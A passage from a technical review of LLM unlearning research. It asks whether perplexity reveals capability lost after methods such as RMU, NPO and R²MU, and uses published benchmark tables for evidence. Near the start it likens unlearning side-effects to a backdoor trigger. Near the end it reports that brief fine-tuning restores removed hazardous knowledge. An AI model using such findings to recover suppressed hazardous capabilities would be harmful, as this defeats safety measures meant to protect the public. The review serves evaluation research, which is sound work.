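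One explanation is that the model learns to perform badly whenever forgotten material appears, whatever else is in the prompt. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. It finds that a single word from the forget set in a harmless question can trigger the poor performance in models unlearned with RMU and similar methods, and proposes adding random noise during unlearning as a remedy. *BLUR* (2025) built a benchmark from mixed questions because existing forget and retain questions were so different that methods looked more effective than they were.

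The problem persists in recent work. After unlearning with *RA²*, a model scored 56.6% on ordinary MMLU questions but only 41.8% when the test combined them with WMDP material. Cutting the method's anchors (the reference points it uses during unlearning) from 5,000 to 512 lowered the mixed score to 37.0%, but this additional damage barely changed the ordinary score.

Perplexity on general text would probably give little warning either, because few passages mention the forgotten subject and averaging dilutes their effect. A better test would use pairs of harmless passages that differ in one term, such as "SARS-CoV-2" in one and "measles" in the other, and score only the words that follow. If $\ell$ is the log loss on those words, the effect of unlearning is

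$$\big(\ell_{\text{new}}^{\text{forgotten}}-\ell_{\text{new}}^{\text{neutral}}\big)-\big(\ell_{\text{old}}^{\text{forgotten}}-\ell_{\text{old}}^{\text{neutral}}\big)$$

Suppose changing the term raises the original model's loss from 2.0 to 2.1 nats and the unlearned model's from 2.0 to 2.9. The unlearned model's loss then rises by 0.8 nats more than the original's, even though unlearning did not change its perplexity on the neutral passages. Thaker and colleagues measured accuracy and word overlap with correct answers, so their results don't show how well such a perplexity test would work.

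### Perplexity as a curve

A corpus graded by distance gives a curve in place of a single figure. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, did this for question answering. They took 584 topics from the biology questions in WMDP, ranked up to about a thousand Wikipedia articles by similarity to each topic, and had a language model write questions about each article. The result was 352,961 questions at known distances from the target. The same approach works for perplexity if one defines

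$$\Delta(d) = \text{average of } \ell_{\text{new}}(x)-\ell_{\text{old}}(x) \text{ over all texts } x \text{ at distance } d$$

Two models with the same overall perplexity can have very different curves. In this invented example, near text makes up 1% of the corpus, intermediate text 9% and distant text 90%:

| Model | Near (nats) | Intermediate (nats) | Distant (nats) | Whole corpus (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
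| A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.028 |
| B | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Perplexity on the whole corpus rises by 2.8% for both models. Model A has become much worse at predicting text close to the target, which a developer might accept after removing hazardous virology but not after removing one person's address. Model B has become slightly worse at everything. If the aim was to remove a whole field of knowledge, its flat curve would also suggest that unlearning had hardly worked.

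Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that accuracy always fell most near the target, but the methods differed in how far the damage spread. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the target, while gradient difference left a large drop even far away. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had shown only minimal losses. Rinberg and colleagues also found that forgetting could be too narrow, since accuracy fell much less on closely related questions than on the WMDP questions.

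Grading test text by distance requires deciding what counts as near the unlearning target. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes text about things directly linked to the target, text about similar but unlinked things, and text with the same sentence structure. If the target is a question about when a Renaissance historian was born, a question about Donald Trump's date of birth is distant in subject but close in form. A scale based only on subject would count it as distant, although Chang's results suggest that it is especially exposed to damage. Automatic rankings also contain errors. In RippleBench, the articles ranked closest to the herbicide Agent Orange include one on an album of the same name and one on the blood orange. Human raters still agreed with the ranking in 85% to 97% of comparisons between a near and a distant topic.

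Each band of text would also need a label for its similarity to the retain set. Otherwise, a small rise in perplexity on distant text could mean either that the damage fades with distance or that the retain set protected that text. Including distant text of a kind that the retain set lacks, such as dialogue or code when the retain set is WikiText, would separate the two explanations.

The curve can also change during unlearning. When Rinberg and colleagues tested eight successive checkpoints, RMU's accuracy declined steadily, while ELM's dropped sharply and then partly recovered. They warn that choosing a checkpoint by validation loss alone can hide such differences, so a developer who uses perplexity to decide when to stop unlearning would need to measure the curve at several checkpoints.

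## Why next-token scores miss failures in long reasoning

Even on well-chosen test text, perplexity only measures how well a model continues text that someone else wrote. To predict token 500, the model receives the 499 correct tokens before it, even if it would have gone wrong at token 20 on its own. In use, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes, and a reasoning model may do this for thousands of tokens before it answers.

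### Given text and the model's own text

Most training uses teacher forcing, in which a model learns to predict each token from the true text before it, as in a perplexity test. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) explains that this training never exposes the model to its own errors, so the text it has to continue in use differs from the text it learned from. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) connects it with compounding errors, which arise when early mistakes accumulate.

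The usual unlearning objectives share this limitation. Their retain losses compare predictions or activations on fixed passages, so they don't measure how the unlearned model continues from its own output. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models in the experiments below learned to reason by imitating chains written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, rather than through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts.

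Perplexity still contains some information about generation. If a model samples every token from its predicted probabilities, its chance of reproducing a reference text of $N$ tokens exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives to those tokens, which is

$$P(\text{exact text}) = e^{-N \times \text{log loss}}$$

The log loss determines how likely the model is to follow the reference text to the end. It doesn't measure what the model does after it departs from that text. The model might reach another valid solution, correct a mistake, or repeat one phrase until it hits the length limit.

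### A thousand steps

Suppose a solution has 1,000 steps of one token each, and a single wrong step spoils the result. A model that takes each step correctly with probability 0.999 completes the solution with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. If unlearning lowers the per-step probability to 0.998, the model succeeds only 14% of the time. Its log loss per token rises from 0.001 to 0.002 nats, which raises perplexity by 0.1%, an increase few developers would worry about.

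The rise looks small because perplexity averages over steps, while success requires every step to be correct. Over $N$ steps, an increase of $\Delta$ in the log loss per step multiplies the chance of success by $e^{-N\Delta}$. Here $N\Delta$ is 1, so the chance of success falls by a factor of 2.7. The same change would lower the chance of success on a 100-step solution only from 90% to 82%. If each step took 20 tokens and only one of them was difficult, averaging over all the tokens would reduce the measured rise in log loss to 0.00005 nats.

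This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Both assumptions matter a great deal:

| Assumption | Success at 0.999 per step | Success at 0.998 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no correction | 37% | 14% |
| All errors fall on half of the problems | 57% | 51% |
| Independent errors, 90% of them corrected | 90% | 82% |

In the second row, the model makes no errors on the easier half of the problems and twice the average number on the harder half. The average error rates are the same as in the first row, but doubling the rate lowers accuracy by only 6 percentage points, because the model had already failed most of the harder problems. In the third row, the model corrects nine out of ten errors, which has the same effect as making a tenth as many.

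Self-correction can also make perplexity less informative. Suppose the model still takes each step correctly with probability 0.999, but unlearning lowers the share of errors it repairs from 90% to 50%. Its success rate on a 1,000-step problem falls from 90% to 61%, but its perplexity on a flawless solution doesn't change, because the solution contains no mistakes to repair. A test text that includes mistakes and their corrections, as reasoning models' chains of thought often do, might reveal part of this loss.

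The example also assumes that the model samples its output. With greedy decoding, the model always picks a token with probability 0.999, so it fails only at steps where it ranks a wrong token first. The same multiplication then applies to the share of steps without such an error, but the log loss doesn't determine that share.

### Do errors really accumulate?

A wrong step can also make later steps worse. For example, a model that makes an error at 0.1% of steps while it is on track, and gets every step wrong after its first error, would average about 5 wrong steps in 100 and about 19 in 200. Doubling the length would almost quadruple the number of wrong steps. If errors did not affect later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

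Researchers disagree about how closely real models resemble this. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues had language models continue both real text and text the models had written themselves. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better. They were only somewhat better, and the difference did not seem to grow as the text went on. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) came to the opposite conclusion. It treats text generation as imitation and borrows a bound on accumulated error from behaviour cloning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. By this measure, models trained with teacher forcing did accumulate errors, perplexity did not capture the accumulation, and models with less exposure bias wrote better text.

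The finding by He and colleagues is a good reason not to apply the 1,000-step calculation to ordinary prose. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so an odd sentence need not spoil the rest, but a wrong sum in the middle of a calculation usually spoils the answer unless the model corrects it. The gap between perplexity and performance should therefore be largest in long mathematical reasoning.

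### Reasoning scores after RMU and NPO

Wang and colleagues used the WMDP materials to remove hazardous knowledge from two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with WikiText as the retain set. They then tested this kind of reasoning on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which consist of competition mathematics, and on GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions with four options each.

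After NPO, the Qwen model scored zero on all three. On GPQA Diamond, guessing would earn about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers at all. RMU did less damage, and the amount depended on the model:

| Model and method | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, original | 53.3 | 93.8 | 50.0 | 73.4 |
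| RMU | 33.3 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 68.2 |
| R²MU without reasoning text | 6.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 68.2 |
| R²MU | 50.0 | 91.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 |
| Llama-8B, original | 33.3 | 86.0 | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| RMU | 26.0 | 86.4 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| R²MU without reasoning text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| R²MU | 33.3 | 84.2 | 40.4 | 46.4 |

Wang and colleagues' own method, R²MU, extends RMU with a term that also disrupts the model's reasoning about the forget set, because RMU had left hazardous information in its reasoning chains. On its own, this term also ruined reasoning on other subjects. A second term prevents this by keeping the activations on worked mathematics solutions close to their original values. With the second term added, both models recovered nearly all of their original scores. The Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 40.0% to 84.2% as Wang and colleagues increased the weight of the second term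 from 0.25 to 1.

Part of this recovery may come from the close resemblance between the protected mathematics solutions and what a model writes for AIME and MATH-500. But scores on the science questions in GPQA Diamond also recovered, so the reasoning text seems to have protected a more general ability to carry a chain of reasoning through to an answer.

Wang and colleagues did not measure perplexity on any of these checkpoints, so their results show that unlearning damaged reasoning, but not that perplexity failed to reflect the damage. The NPO model's perplexity on WikiText may have risen so much that no developer would have accepted it. A modest rise is more plausible for RMU, because WikiText was the retain set.

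The MMLU scores offer some indirect evidence. Evaluators commonly score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four options right after the question, so each question tests a single prediction after given text. The three unlearned Qwen models in the table are within 0.2 points of each other on MMLU, but their MATH-500 scores range from 26.2% to 91.0%. For the Llama model, MMLU scores were almost the same for a checkpoint that solved 84.2% of MATH-500 and one that solved none of it. Perplexity could have the same weakness, but it covers many more predictions than MMLU and might have reflected the difference.

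### Reasoning that collapses into loops

Zero accuracy can mean that a model reasons badly or that it never reaches an answer. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) examined the second possibility on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU in which every answer comes with a chain of reasoning. They unlearned 1%, 5% and 10% of the invented authors from the Llama-8B model and asked it about those authors. After unlearning with R²MU, the model's reasoning collapsed on 95%, 100% and 99.3% of the questions, respectively. In one case, it wrote 1,523 "sentences" containing only punctuation and never produced the marker that closes the chain, so it gave no answer. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reasoning collapsed in 90.7% of the answers that leaked nothing.

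These rates apply only to questions about forgotten authors. Collapse on those questions may be unacceptable in a product, but it is not a loss of general capability. For questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts, Maccoby and Wang computed a utility score from the answers' similarity to the correct ones and the variety of their words. R²MU lowered this score from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585 in the Llama model, so it did make ordinary answers worse. But Maccoby and Wang did not count collapses on these questions, and the score doesn't show how many answers ended in loops.

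Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, provide the missing comparison. They rated responses to forget-set questions from 0 to 1, with an automatic zero for severe repetition or a missing closing marker, and tested the same kind of models on general reasoning. Their own method, GUARD, trains a model to replace the forgotten reasoning with a coherent chain that ends in a refusal. These are the results for the Llama-8B model after unlearning 5% of the authors:

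| Method | Response quality, forget set | MATH-500 (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 55 | 52 | 37 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 42 | 46 | 36 |
| Gradient difference | 0.16 | 41 | 39 | 32 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.33 | 44 | 50 | 27 |
| Training to refuse | 0.32 | 47 | 56 | 31 |
| R²MU | 0.02 | 47 | 40 | 30 |
| GUARD | 0.85 | 53 | 54 | 34 |

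After unlearning with R²MU, almost all of the model's responses about forgotten authors were unusable, but its MATH-500 score fell by only 8 points. With gradient ascent, the responses on the forget set were better, but the MATH-500 score fell by 13 points. The share of unusable responses on forget-set questions is therefore a poor guide to the damage elsewhere, and evaluators need to measure it separately on ordinary questions.

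The R²MU scores warrant some caution because Yan and colleagues report three identical reasoning scores for R²MU after a different unlearning task, which would be very unlikely for two separately trained models. They also measured only 55% on MATH-500 for the original model, while Wang and colleagues measured 86%, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

The REDaCT and GUARD comparisons both document damage, but neither includes perplexity on these checkpoints, so they don't test whether perplexity would have revealed it. Ordinary perplexity would probably be a poor detector of loops, because a reasoning chain needs its closing marker only once. If unlearning lowers the marker's probability from 0.9 to 0.001 at the point where a chain of 5,000 tokens should end, the loss on that token rises by 6.8 nats, but the average rises by only 0.0014. WikiText contains no such markers, so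 perplexity on WikiText can't reflect a change that affects only them. Measuring perplexity on the model's own output would not help either, since repetitive text scores well, as it did in the comparison by Dong and colleagues.

REDaCT is an extreme case because it greatly changes how the system behaves on the forget set without changing the underlying model's perplexity on any text. It leaves the model's weights alone and monitors the reasoning chain as the model writes it. When a sentence reveals something about a forgotten author, the system cuts the chain there and steers the model towards a refusal. In Maccoby and Wang's main test, the Llama model refused every forget-set question coherently and kept a utility score of at least 0.771.

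### Judged reasoning in multimodal models

A model can also give the right answer after a chain of reasoning that makes no sense. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested for this in models that take both images and text. Their benchmark contains questions about 500 invented people and 153 celebrities. To measure how much reasoning survived unlearning, they had another model judge each chain three times and counted it as valid if it passed at least twice. A valid chain had to be coherent, support its answer, and use only facts from the person's profile or picture.

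In Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, every tested method that changed the weights lowered the share of valid reasoning chains, including on people the model was supposed to remember. R²MU severely damaged the chains and often made the model repeat words such as "wait". Yet the model's accuracy on questions about people it was supposed to remember fell only slightly, from 54.1% to 52.8% for multiple choice and from 30.0% to 28.5% for fill-in-the-blank. Scoring the answers alone would have missed much of the change in the chains.

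The judge would fail a reasoning chain that used correct outside knowledge, and questions about a person's job or hobby require far fewer steps than competition mathematics. The results are good evidence that unlearning disturbed how these models explain their answers, but weaker evidence about their ability to solve long problems.

Li and colleagues used perplexity on the retain set to decide when to stop gradient ascent before it ruined the model. The share of valid reasoning chains fell anyway. In one example, the model answered a question about a forgotten person's hobby with a long string of digits as its reasoning and an empty answer. This suggests that monitoring perplexity was not enough to protect reasoning, but they published neither the perplexities nor the stopping threshold, so retain-set perplexity may already have risen considerably by the time they stopped.

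### Testing for the gap directly

An evaluator could use the design that He and colleagues applied to ordinary text to find out whether an unlearned model can no longer take individual reasoning steps, or can still take each step but fails to finish. The evaluator would measure the log loss of the original and unlearned models on correct solutions written by a third model, so as not to favour the original. Both models would then continue the same solutions from several starting points, and the evaluator would record how often each reached the right answer.

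In this test, the unlearned model from the 1,000-step example, with a success rate of 0.998 per step, should finish 14% of solutions from the beginning, 37% from halfway and 61% when only 250 steps remain. If it did much better than this from the beginning, it would probably be correcting some of its errors or finding other routes to the answer. If it still almost never finished with 250 steps left, the problem would more likely be in the last part of the chain, such as a failure to produce the closing marker.

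## Edited models on which both perplexity and task scores were measured

Testing perplexity directly as a proxy for capability requires perplexity and task scores from the same checkpoints. In the studies that report both, perplexity rises in nearly every model that has collapsed, but some of the models with the highest perplexities still work. The evidence that perplexity can rank mildly damaged models is weaker and less consistent.

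### Perplexity as an alarm for collapse

The best evidence for perplexity comes from model editing, which replaces single facts in a trained model. One editing method, ROME, inserts a new fact by changing one weight matrix. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert into GPT-J, an older open model, the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. After this single edit, the model could no longer write coherent text. Running benchmarks after each of tens of thousands of edits would have taken too long, so they looked for a faster way to detect such damage.

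They measured perplexity on 1,000 sentences from books, Wikipedia and OpenWebText. They then edited GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b to produce versions of each model at 23 levels of perplexity. Twenty levels were between the original value and 1,000, and the other three were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. The editing method and the number of edits could differ between versions. A single ROME edit raised Llama2-7b's perplexity to almost 10,000, while 18 successive edits by fine-tuning raised it only to 97.

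Task scores fell as perplexity rose in all three models, and the rank correlation was statistically significant for every task (p < 0.01). The correlation was weaker for two question-answering tasks because their scores reached zero early and could not fall further as perplexity kept rising.

Perplexity also detected damage better than locality, an established measure of whether an edit changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. One edited GPT-2-XL had a perfect locality score, but its perplexity was 6,275 and its accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, was 54.6%, close to guessing. Another had a locality score of zero but almost the same perplexity and PIQA accuracy as the original model. Using a perplexity of 1,000 as the threshold for collapse, Yang and colleagues found 77 single ROME edits that caused GPT-2-XL to collapse, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama2-7b.

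### How a wide range strengthens the correlation

The perplexity levels for Llama2-7b range from 37 to about 50,000. If the lowest twenty were evenly spaced on a linear scale, they were about 50 apart, and at most two edited versions had less than three times the original model's perplexity. Developers usually have to judge much smaller increases after unlearning.

As with newly trained models, a correlation over such a wide range says little about small differences, and a simple calculation shows how little. Suppose that a task score $S$ falls in a straight line as the log loss $L$ rises, with some scatter $\varepsilon$ from everything that perplexity misses:

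$$S = a - bL + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{correlation} = \frac{-b\,\sigma_L}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_L^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are the standard deviations of the log loss and the scatter. If the score falls by 20 points per nat with a scatter of 2 points, the correlation is −0.995 when the models' log losses have a standard deviation of 1 nat. It is only −0.45 when that standard deviation is 0.05 nats, although the line and the scatter are the same.

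Yang and colleagues also published scores for Llama2-7b after long sequences of edits. The "hard" edits in this table had each ruined at least one of the three models on its own:

| Editing method and edits | Perplexity | PIQA (%) | MMLU, four subjects (%) | LAMBADA (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.25 | 78.5 | 36.9 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
| ROME, normal | 37.5 | 78.0 | 36.8 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
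| MEMIT, normal | 99.8 | 70.7 | 28.3 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning, normal | 2,170 | 57.6 | 27.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND, hard | 40,700 | 52.9 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME, hard | 119 billion | 54.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Guessing | – | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models at the bottom of the table have no capability left to rank. The last model's perplexity is about three million times that of the model above it, but its PIQA score is slightly higher.

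The MEMIT model's perplexity was 2.7 times the original value but only a tenth of the threshold for collapse. The model kept almost three quarters of its advantage over guessing on PIQA but little more than a quarter on MMLU. Its score on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall without answer options, dropped from 18.6% to 1.2%. By the perplexity threshold, this model would not count as collapsed, but a developer who cared about factual knowledge would reject it. Yang and colleagues recommend using perplexity to detect drastic changes, not to compare capability precisely.

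### Unlearned models in reverse order

Doshi and Stickland (2024) provide the same kind of evidence about unlearning in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*. They compared RMU with LLMU on Zephyr-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran LLMU as gradient ascent on the forget set with a KL penalty on the retain set. One target was the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, and the other was all of biology, represented by Wikipedia articles.

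For every combination, they looked for a checkpoint that scored below 20% on the unlearning target but above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions and converses. They measured perplexity on OpenWebText. These are the results for Llama, with MMLU scores where the paper states them:

| Method and target | Perplexity | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
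|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.6 | – | – |
| RMU, WMDP | 16.5 | – | – |
| LLMU, WMDP | 25.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 |
| RMU, biology | 38.6 | 64.1 | 54.6 |
| LLMU, biology | 2,870 | 64.1 | 60.7 |

Among the three unlearned models with MMLU scores, those with higher perplexity lost less accuracy. LLMU multiplied perplexity by 211 and lowered MMLU by 3.4 points when the target was biology. It nearly doubled perplexity but lowered MMLU by 13.9 points when the target was WMDP.

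Part of this reversal may come from the scoring. Doshi and Stickland left ten biology-related subjects out of MMLU for the biology models, which were supposed to forget them, but kept all 57 subjects for the WMDP models. The original Llama scored 69.6% on those ten subjects, and after LLMU it scored 3.0% on the biology questions in WMDP. If its score on the ten subjects had also fallen to 3.0%, that alone would have lowered the MMLU average by 11.7 points. The true effect was probably smaller, since WMDP covers a narrow part of biology, but some of the 13.9 points may well be intended forgetting.

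The two biology models allow a fairer comparison because their MMLU scores cover the same subjects. The LLMU model scored 6.1 points higher on MMLU than the RMU model, even though its perplexity was 74 times as high.

Perplexity was consistent with the task scores in other cases. With WMDP as the target, the Llama model had lower perplexity after RMU than after LLMU, and RMU also achieved the better trade-off between forgetting and general performance. Of all eight models, Zephyr after RMU on WMDP had the smallest increase in perplexity, from 7.90 to 8.49, and was the only one without a noticeable drop in MMLU and MT-Bench.

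The mismatch between perplexity and task scores was most extreme for Zephyr after LLMU on biology, which had a perplexity of 2.13 billion. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary would have a perplexity of only 50,000. Yet to meet the selection rule, this checkpoint must still have been able to answer most MMLU questions and hold a passable conversation.

### A few passages can dominate the average

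A perplexity of 2.13 billion means an average loss of 21.5 nats per token. A model that can hold a conversation is unlikely to predict all ordinary text that badly, so very large losses on a small part of the test text may have dominated the average.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, show how large such losses can be. They applied 12 unlearning methods to four models and measured perplexity separately on hazardous text, related harmless text and WikiText. Gradient ascent on WMDP multiplied the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology text by about $10^{70}$, which is a loss increase of 161 nats per token. An increase that large on 3.3% of a corpus's tokens, with the rest unaffected, would raise overall perplexity 211-fold, the same rise measured in Doshi and Stickland's Llama model after LLMU on biology.

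OpenWebText must contain some biology, so this explanation is plausible, but Doshi and Stickland did not publish losses by passage. The median increase in loss across passages would settle the question. It would be close to zero if the damage were confined to a few passages, and large if the model had become worse at predicting text generally.

Gentler methods can produce the same effect. In the same Llama model, NPO multiplied perplexity on hazardous biology text by about $10^{31}$ but raised perplexity on WikiText by only 7%. If one token in a hundred in a test sample came from such text, perplexity on the whole sample would roughly double. Two evaluators using slightly different samples of web text could therefore reach opposite conclusions about this model.

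### Damage that affects every task alike

The strongest support for ranking mild damage by perplexity comes from Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*. Their method, LOCUS, finds the parts of a model that most affect the target ability. It then changes them mainly in directions that matter little for other text. They compared LOCUS with gradient ascent, gradient difference and a method that changes internal representations, at similar levels of forgetting on WMDP. They did this on Qwen3-8B and on smaller models from the Gemma and Phi families. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

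| Method | WikiText-2 perplexity | MMLU (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | HellaSwag (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.42 | 67.4 | 59.2 | 79.8 | 54.1 |
| LOCUS | 8.91 | 64.9 | 56.6 | 76.8 | 52.1 |
| Representation-based | 9.85 | 62.5 | 54.9 | 74.6 | 50.7 |
| Gradient difference | 11.20 | 60.2 | 52.8 | 72.1 | 48.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.85 | 56.8 | 49.1 | 68.4 | 46.2 |

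The four methods rank in the same order on perplexity as on every benchmark, and this also holds for the other two model families. Perplexity rose by 5% to 77% across the three models, far less than in Yang and colleagues' collapsed models.

The damage in these models was unusually even. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-8B retained between 83% and 86% of its original score on each of the four benchmarks. If all abilities decline together, almost any measure will rank the models correctly, and perplexity takes the least compute. Das and Roy scored the multiple-choice tasks by comparing the probabilities of the options, so the results do not cover long written solutions.

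Perplexity was a less reliable guide to how far task scores fell. In Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent raised the log loss by 0.57 nats and lowered MMLU by 10.6 points, or about 19 points per nat. LOCUS lowered MMLU by about 44 points per nat. Scaling down the gradient ascent result would have predicted a drop of 1.1 points for LOCUS, but the actual drop was 2.5. The ratio varies even more between studies. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-Neo model lost only 0.1 points on its nine tasks when perplexity rose by 38%.

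Das and Roy also combine the five measures into a single figure for retained utility. They report 87.4% for Qwen3-8B after gradient ascent, but applying their formula to the scores in the table gives about 79%, so this combined figure is best ignored.

### Twelve methods on the same models

Ataee and Triantafillou tested more methods, and the damage was less even. For the WMDP experiments, they published WikiText perplexity and accuracy on MMLU, leaving out three subjects close to the target. Their figures give these rank correlations between perplexity and accuracy, where −1 would be perfect:

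| Model | All 12 methods | Without the four most destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.76 | −0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.79 | −0.45 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.68 | −0.42 |

The four most destructive methods, gradient ascent, gradient difference, SPUL and LoKU with FILA, lowered accuracy by at least 14 points in all three models, often to chance level. Much of the overall correlation comes from the difference between these four methods and the other eight.

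With only eight methods, one can change the correlation substantially. Obliviate multiplied the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B by 1.7 without lowering its accuracy. Without Obliviate, the values in the last column become −0.87, −0.65 and −0.51. Perplexity therefore contains some information about mild damage, but a developer would not know in advance which method is the exception. The accuracies are also uncertain by about one point, because the test used only 40 questions per subject.

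By contrast, perplexity understated the damage from Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose by only 2%, but its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 61.4%. RMU itself raised Zephyr's perplexity by 10% and lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points. In Doshi and Stickland's study, RMU on the same target raised Zephyr's perplexity by 7.5% without a noticeable drop in MMLU. The two studies used different test text and different RMU checkpoints, so they are not exactly comparable, but a perplexity rise of this size can clearly accompany very different amounts of damage.

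In Zephyr, gradient ascent multiplied WikiText perplexity by 13 and reduced accuracy from 60.4% to 26.3%. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, multiplied perplexity by almost 800, but accuracy was still 58.4%. Any perplexity threshold that rejected the collapsed gradient ascent model would therefore also have rejected the working SimNPO model. A few passages may again be responsible for SimNPO's rise in perplexity. If loss on 5% of the WikiText tokens had increased as much as it did on hazardous biology text, those tokens would account for the whole rise.

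After gradient ascent, the fourth model, Qwen3-32B, had about $10^{70}$ times higher perplexity on hazardous biology text, yet it still answered 82.8% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, slightly more than before. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar rise in perplexity, but its accuracy was at chance level. The Qwen results are weak evidence for or against perplexity as a proxy for general capability until someone repeats the tests.

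### A measure based on gradients

Ataee and Triantafillou do not use perplexity to classify unlearned models. Their main criterion, CoFi, measures how strongly the loss on a set of texts responds to each weight. The sensitivity $s_i$ of weight $i$ and the overall change through unlearning are

$$s_i = \text{average of } g_i(x)^2 \text{ over all texts } x, \qquad \Delta\text{CoFi} = \frac{\lVert s^{\text{old}}-s^{\text{new}}\rVert}{\lVert s^{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

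where $g_i(x)$ is the gradient of the total next-token loss on text $x$ with respect to weight $i$, and $s^{\text{old}}$ and $s^{\text{new}}$ list the sensitivities of all measured weights before and after unlearning.

Like perplexity, the size of the change on WikiText is a poor guide to how much capability a model has lost. In Zephyr, the change was 16.9% after NPO, which left the model mostly intact, and 14.7% after gradient ascent, which ruined it. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore divide the WikiText change by the change on hazardous text or on related harmless text, whichever is larger. The ratio is 0.48 for NPO and 1.33 for gradient ascent, and their threshold is 0.75.

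Su and colleagues divide increases in log loss in the same way, but doing so would not have helped here. The increase on WikiText divided by the increase on hazardous biology text is about 0.03 for NPO and 0.01 for gradient ascent, so gradient ascent would look more targeted.

When Ataee and Triantafillou used SPUL to remove news articles from the two Llama models, WikiText perplexity rose 21-fold and 23-fold, but CoFi on the articles changed by only 0.03%. They conclude that SPUL made the models less fluent and that only perplexity showed this. But they published task scores only for the WMDP experiments, so it is unknown whether these two models lost any ability.

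### Lost and suppressed abilities

A low score after unlearning can mean that an ability is gone, or that it is still in the weights but the model no longer uses it. Brief further training can distinguish the two. If the model recovers the ability from text that does not teach it, the ability was probably only suppressed.

Ataee and Triantafillou trained the unlearned models for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, about 60 small updates. In Zephyr unlearned with gradient ascent, this training raised accuracy on general MMLU questions from 26.3% to 54.5%, compared with 60.4% before unlearning. Fifty documents on hazardous topics could not have taught the model law, history and mathematics, so most of the apparently destroyed knowledge must have survived. In Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with the same method, accuracy rose only from 26.8% to 28.7%. This does not prove the knowledge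 was gone, because longer training might have brought it back.

Accuracy just after unlearning could not have predicted this difference, since both models scored close to chance. Perplexity might have, because it had risen 13-fold in Zephyr and more than 600-fold in Llama. Zephyr's perplexity also rose more after gradient difference and after LoKU with FILA than after gradient ascent, and those two versions stayed collapsed under the same training. The evidence comes from only a handful of models, but it suggests that perplexity could be useful when task scores are already close to chance.

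Milder losses were often reversible too. Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.9 points on general questions after SimNPO, and the extra training restored 4.3 of them. It lost 4.3 points after Adaptive-RMU, and the extra training restored 3.2.

The forgotten knowledge is also easy to recover. When Doshi and Stickland trained their unlearned models on OpenWebText, accuracy on the unlearning targets returned to about its original level, usually within 100 steps. A developer can repair suppressed general capability with a little training, but the same training may restore the hazardous knowledge.

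### Thresholds for large and small increases

A developer who uses perplexity to approve models needs a threshold. The two Llama models and Zephyr, each unlearned with 12 methods, provide 36 checkpoints for testing one. Of these, 12 lost at least 14 points of general accuracy, 6 lost between 3.2 and 8.5 points, and 18 lost less than 3 points or nothing. The table shows how many in each group a threshold on WikiText perplexity would have rejected:

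| Rejected if perplexity rises by more than | Severe loss (of 12) | Moderate loss (of 6) | Little or no loss (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| about 6% | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Both thresholds reject every severely damaged model. The looser one misses most of the moderately damaged ones, and the stricter one rejects almost half of the models that had lost little or nothing. The boundaries between the groups are somewhat arbitrary, and three models counted as having little loss had lost 2.8 or 2.9 points.

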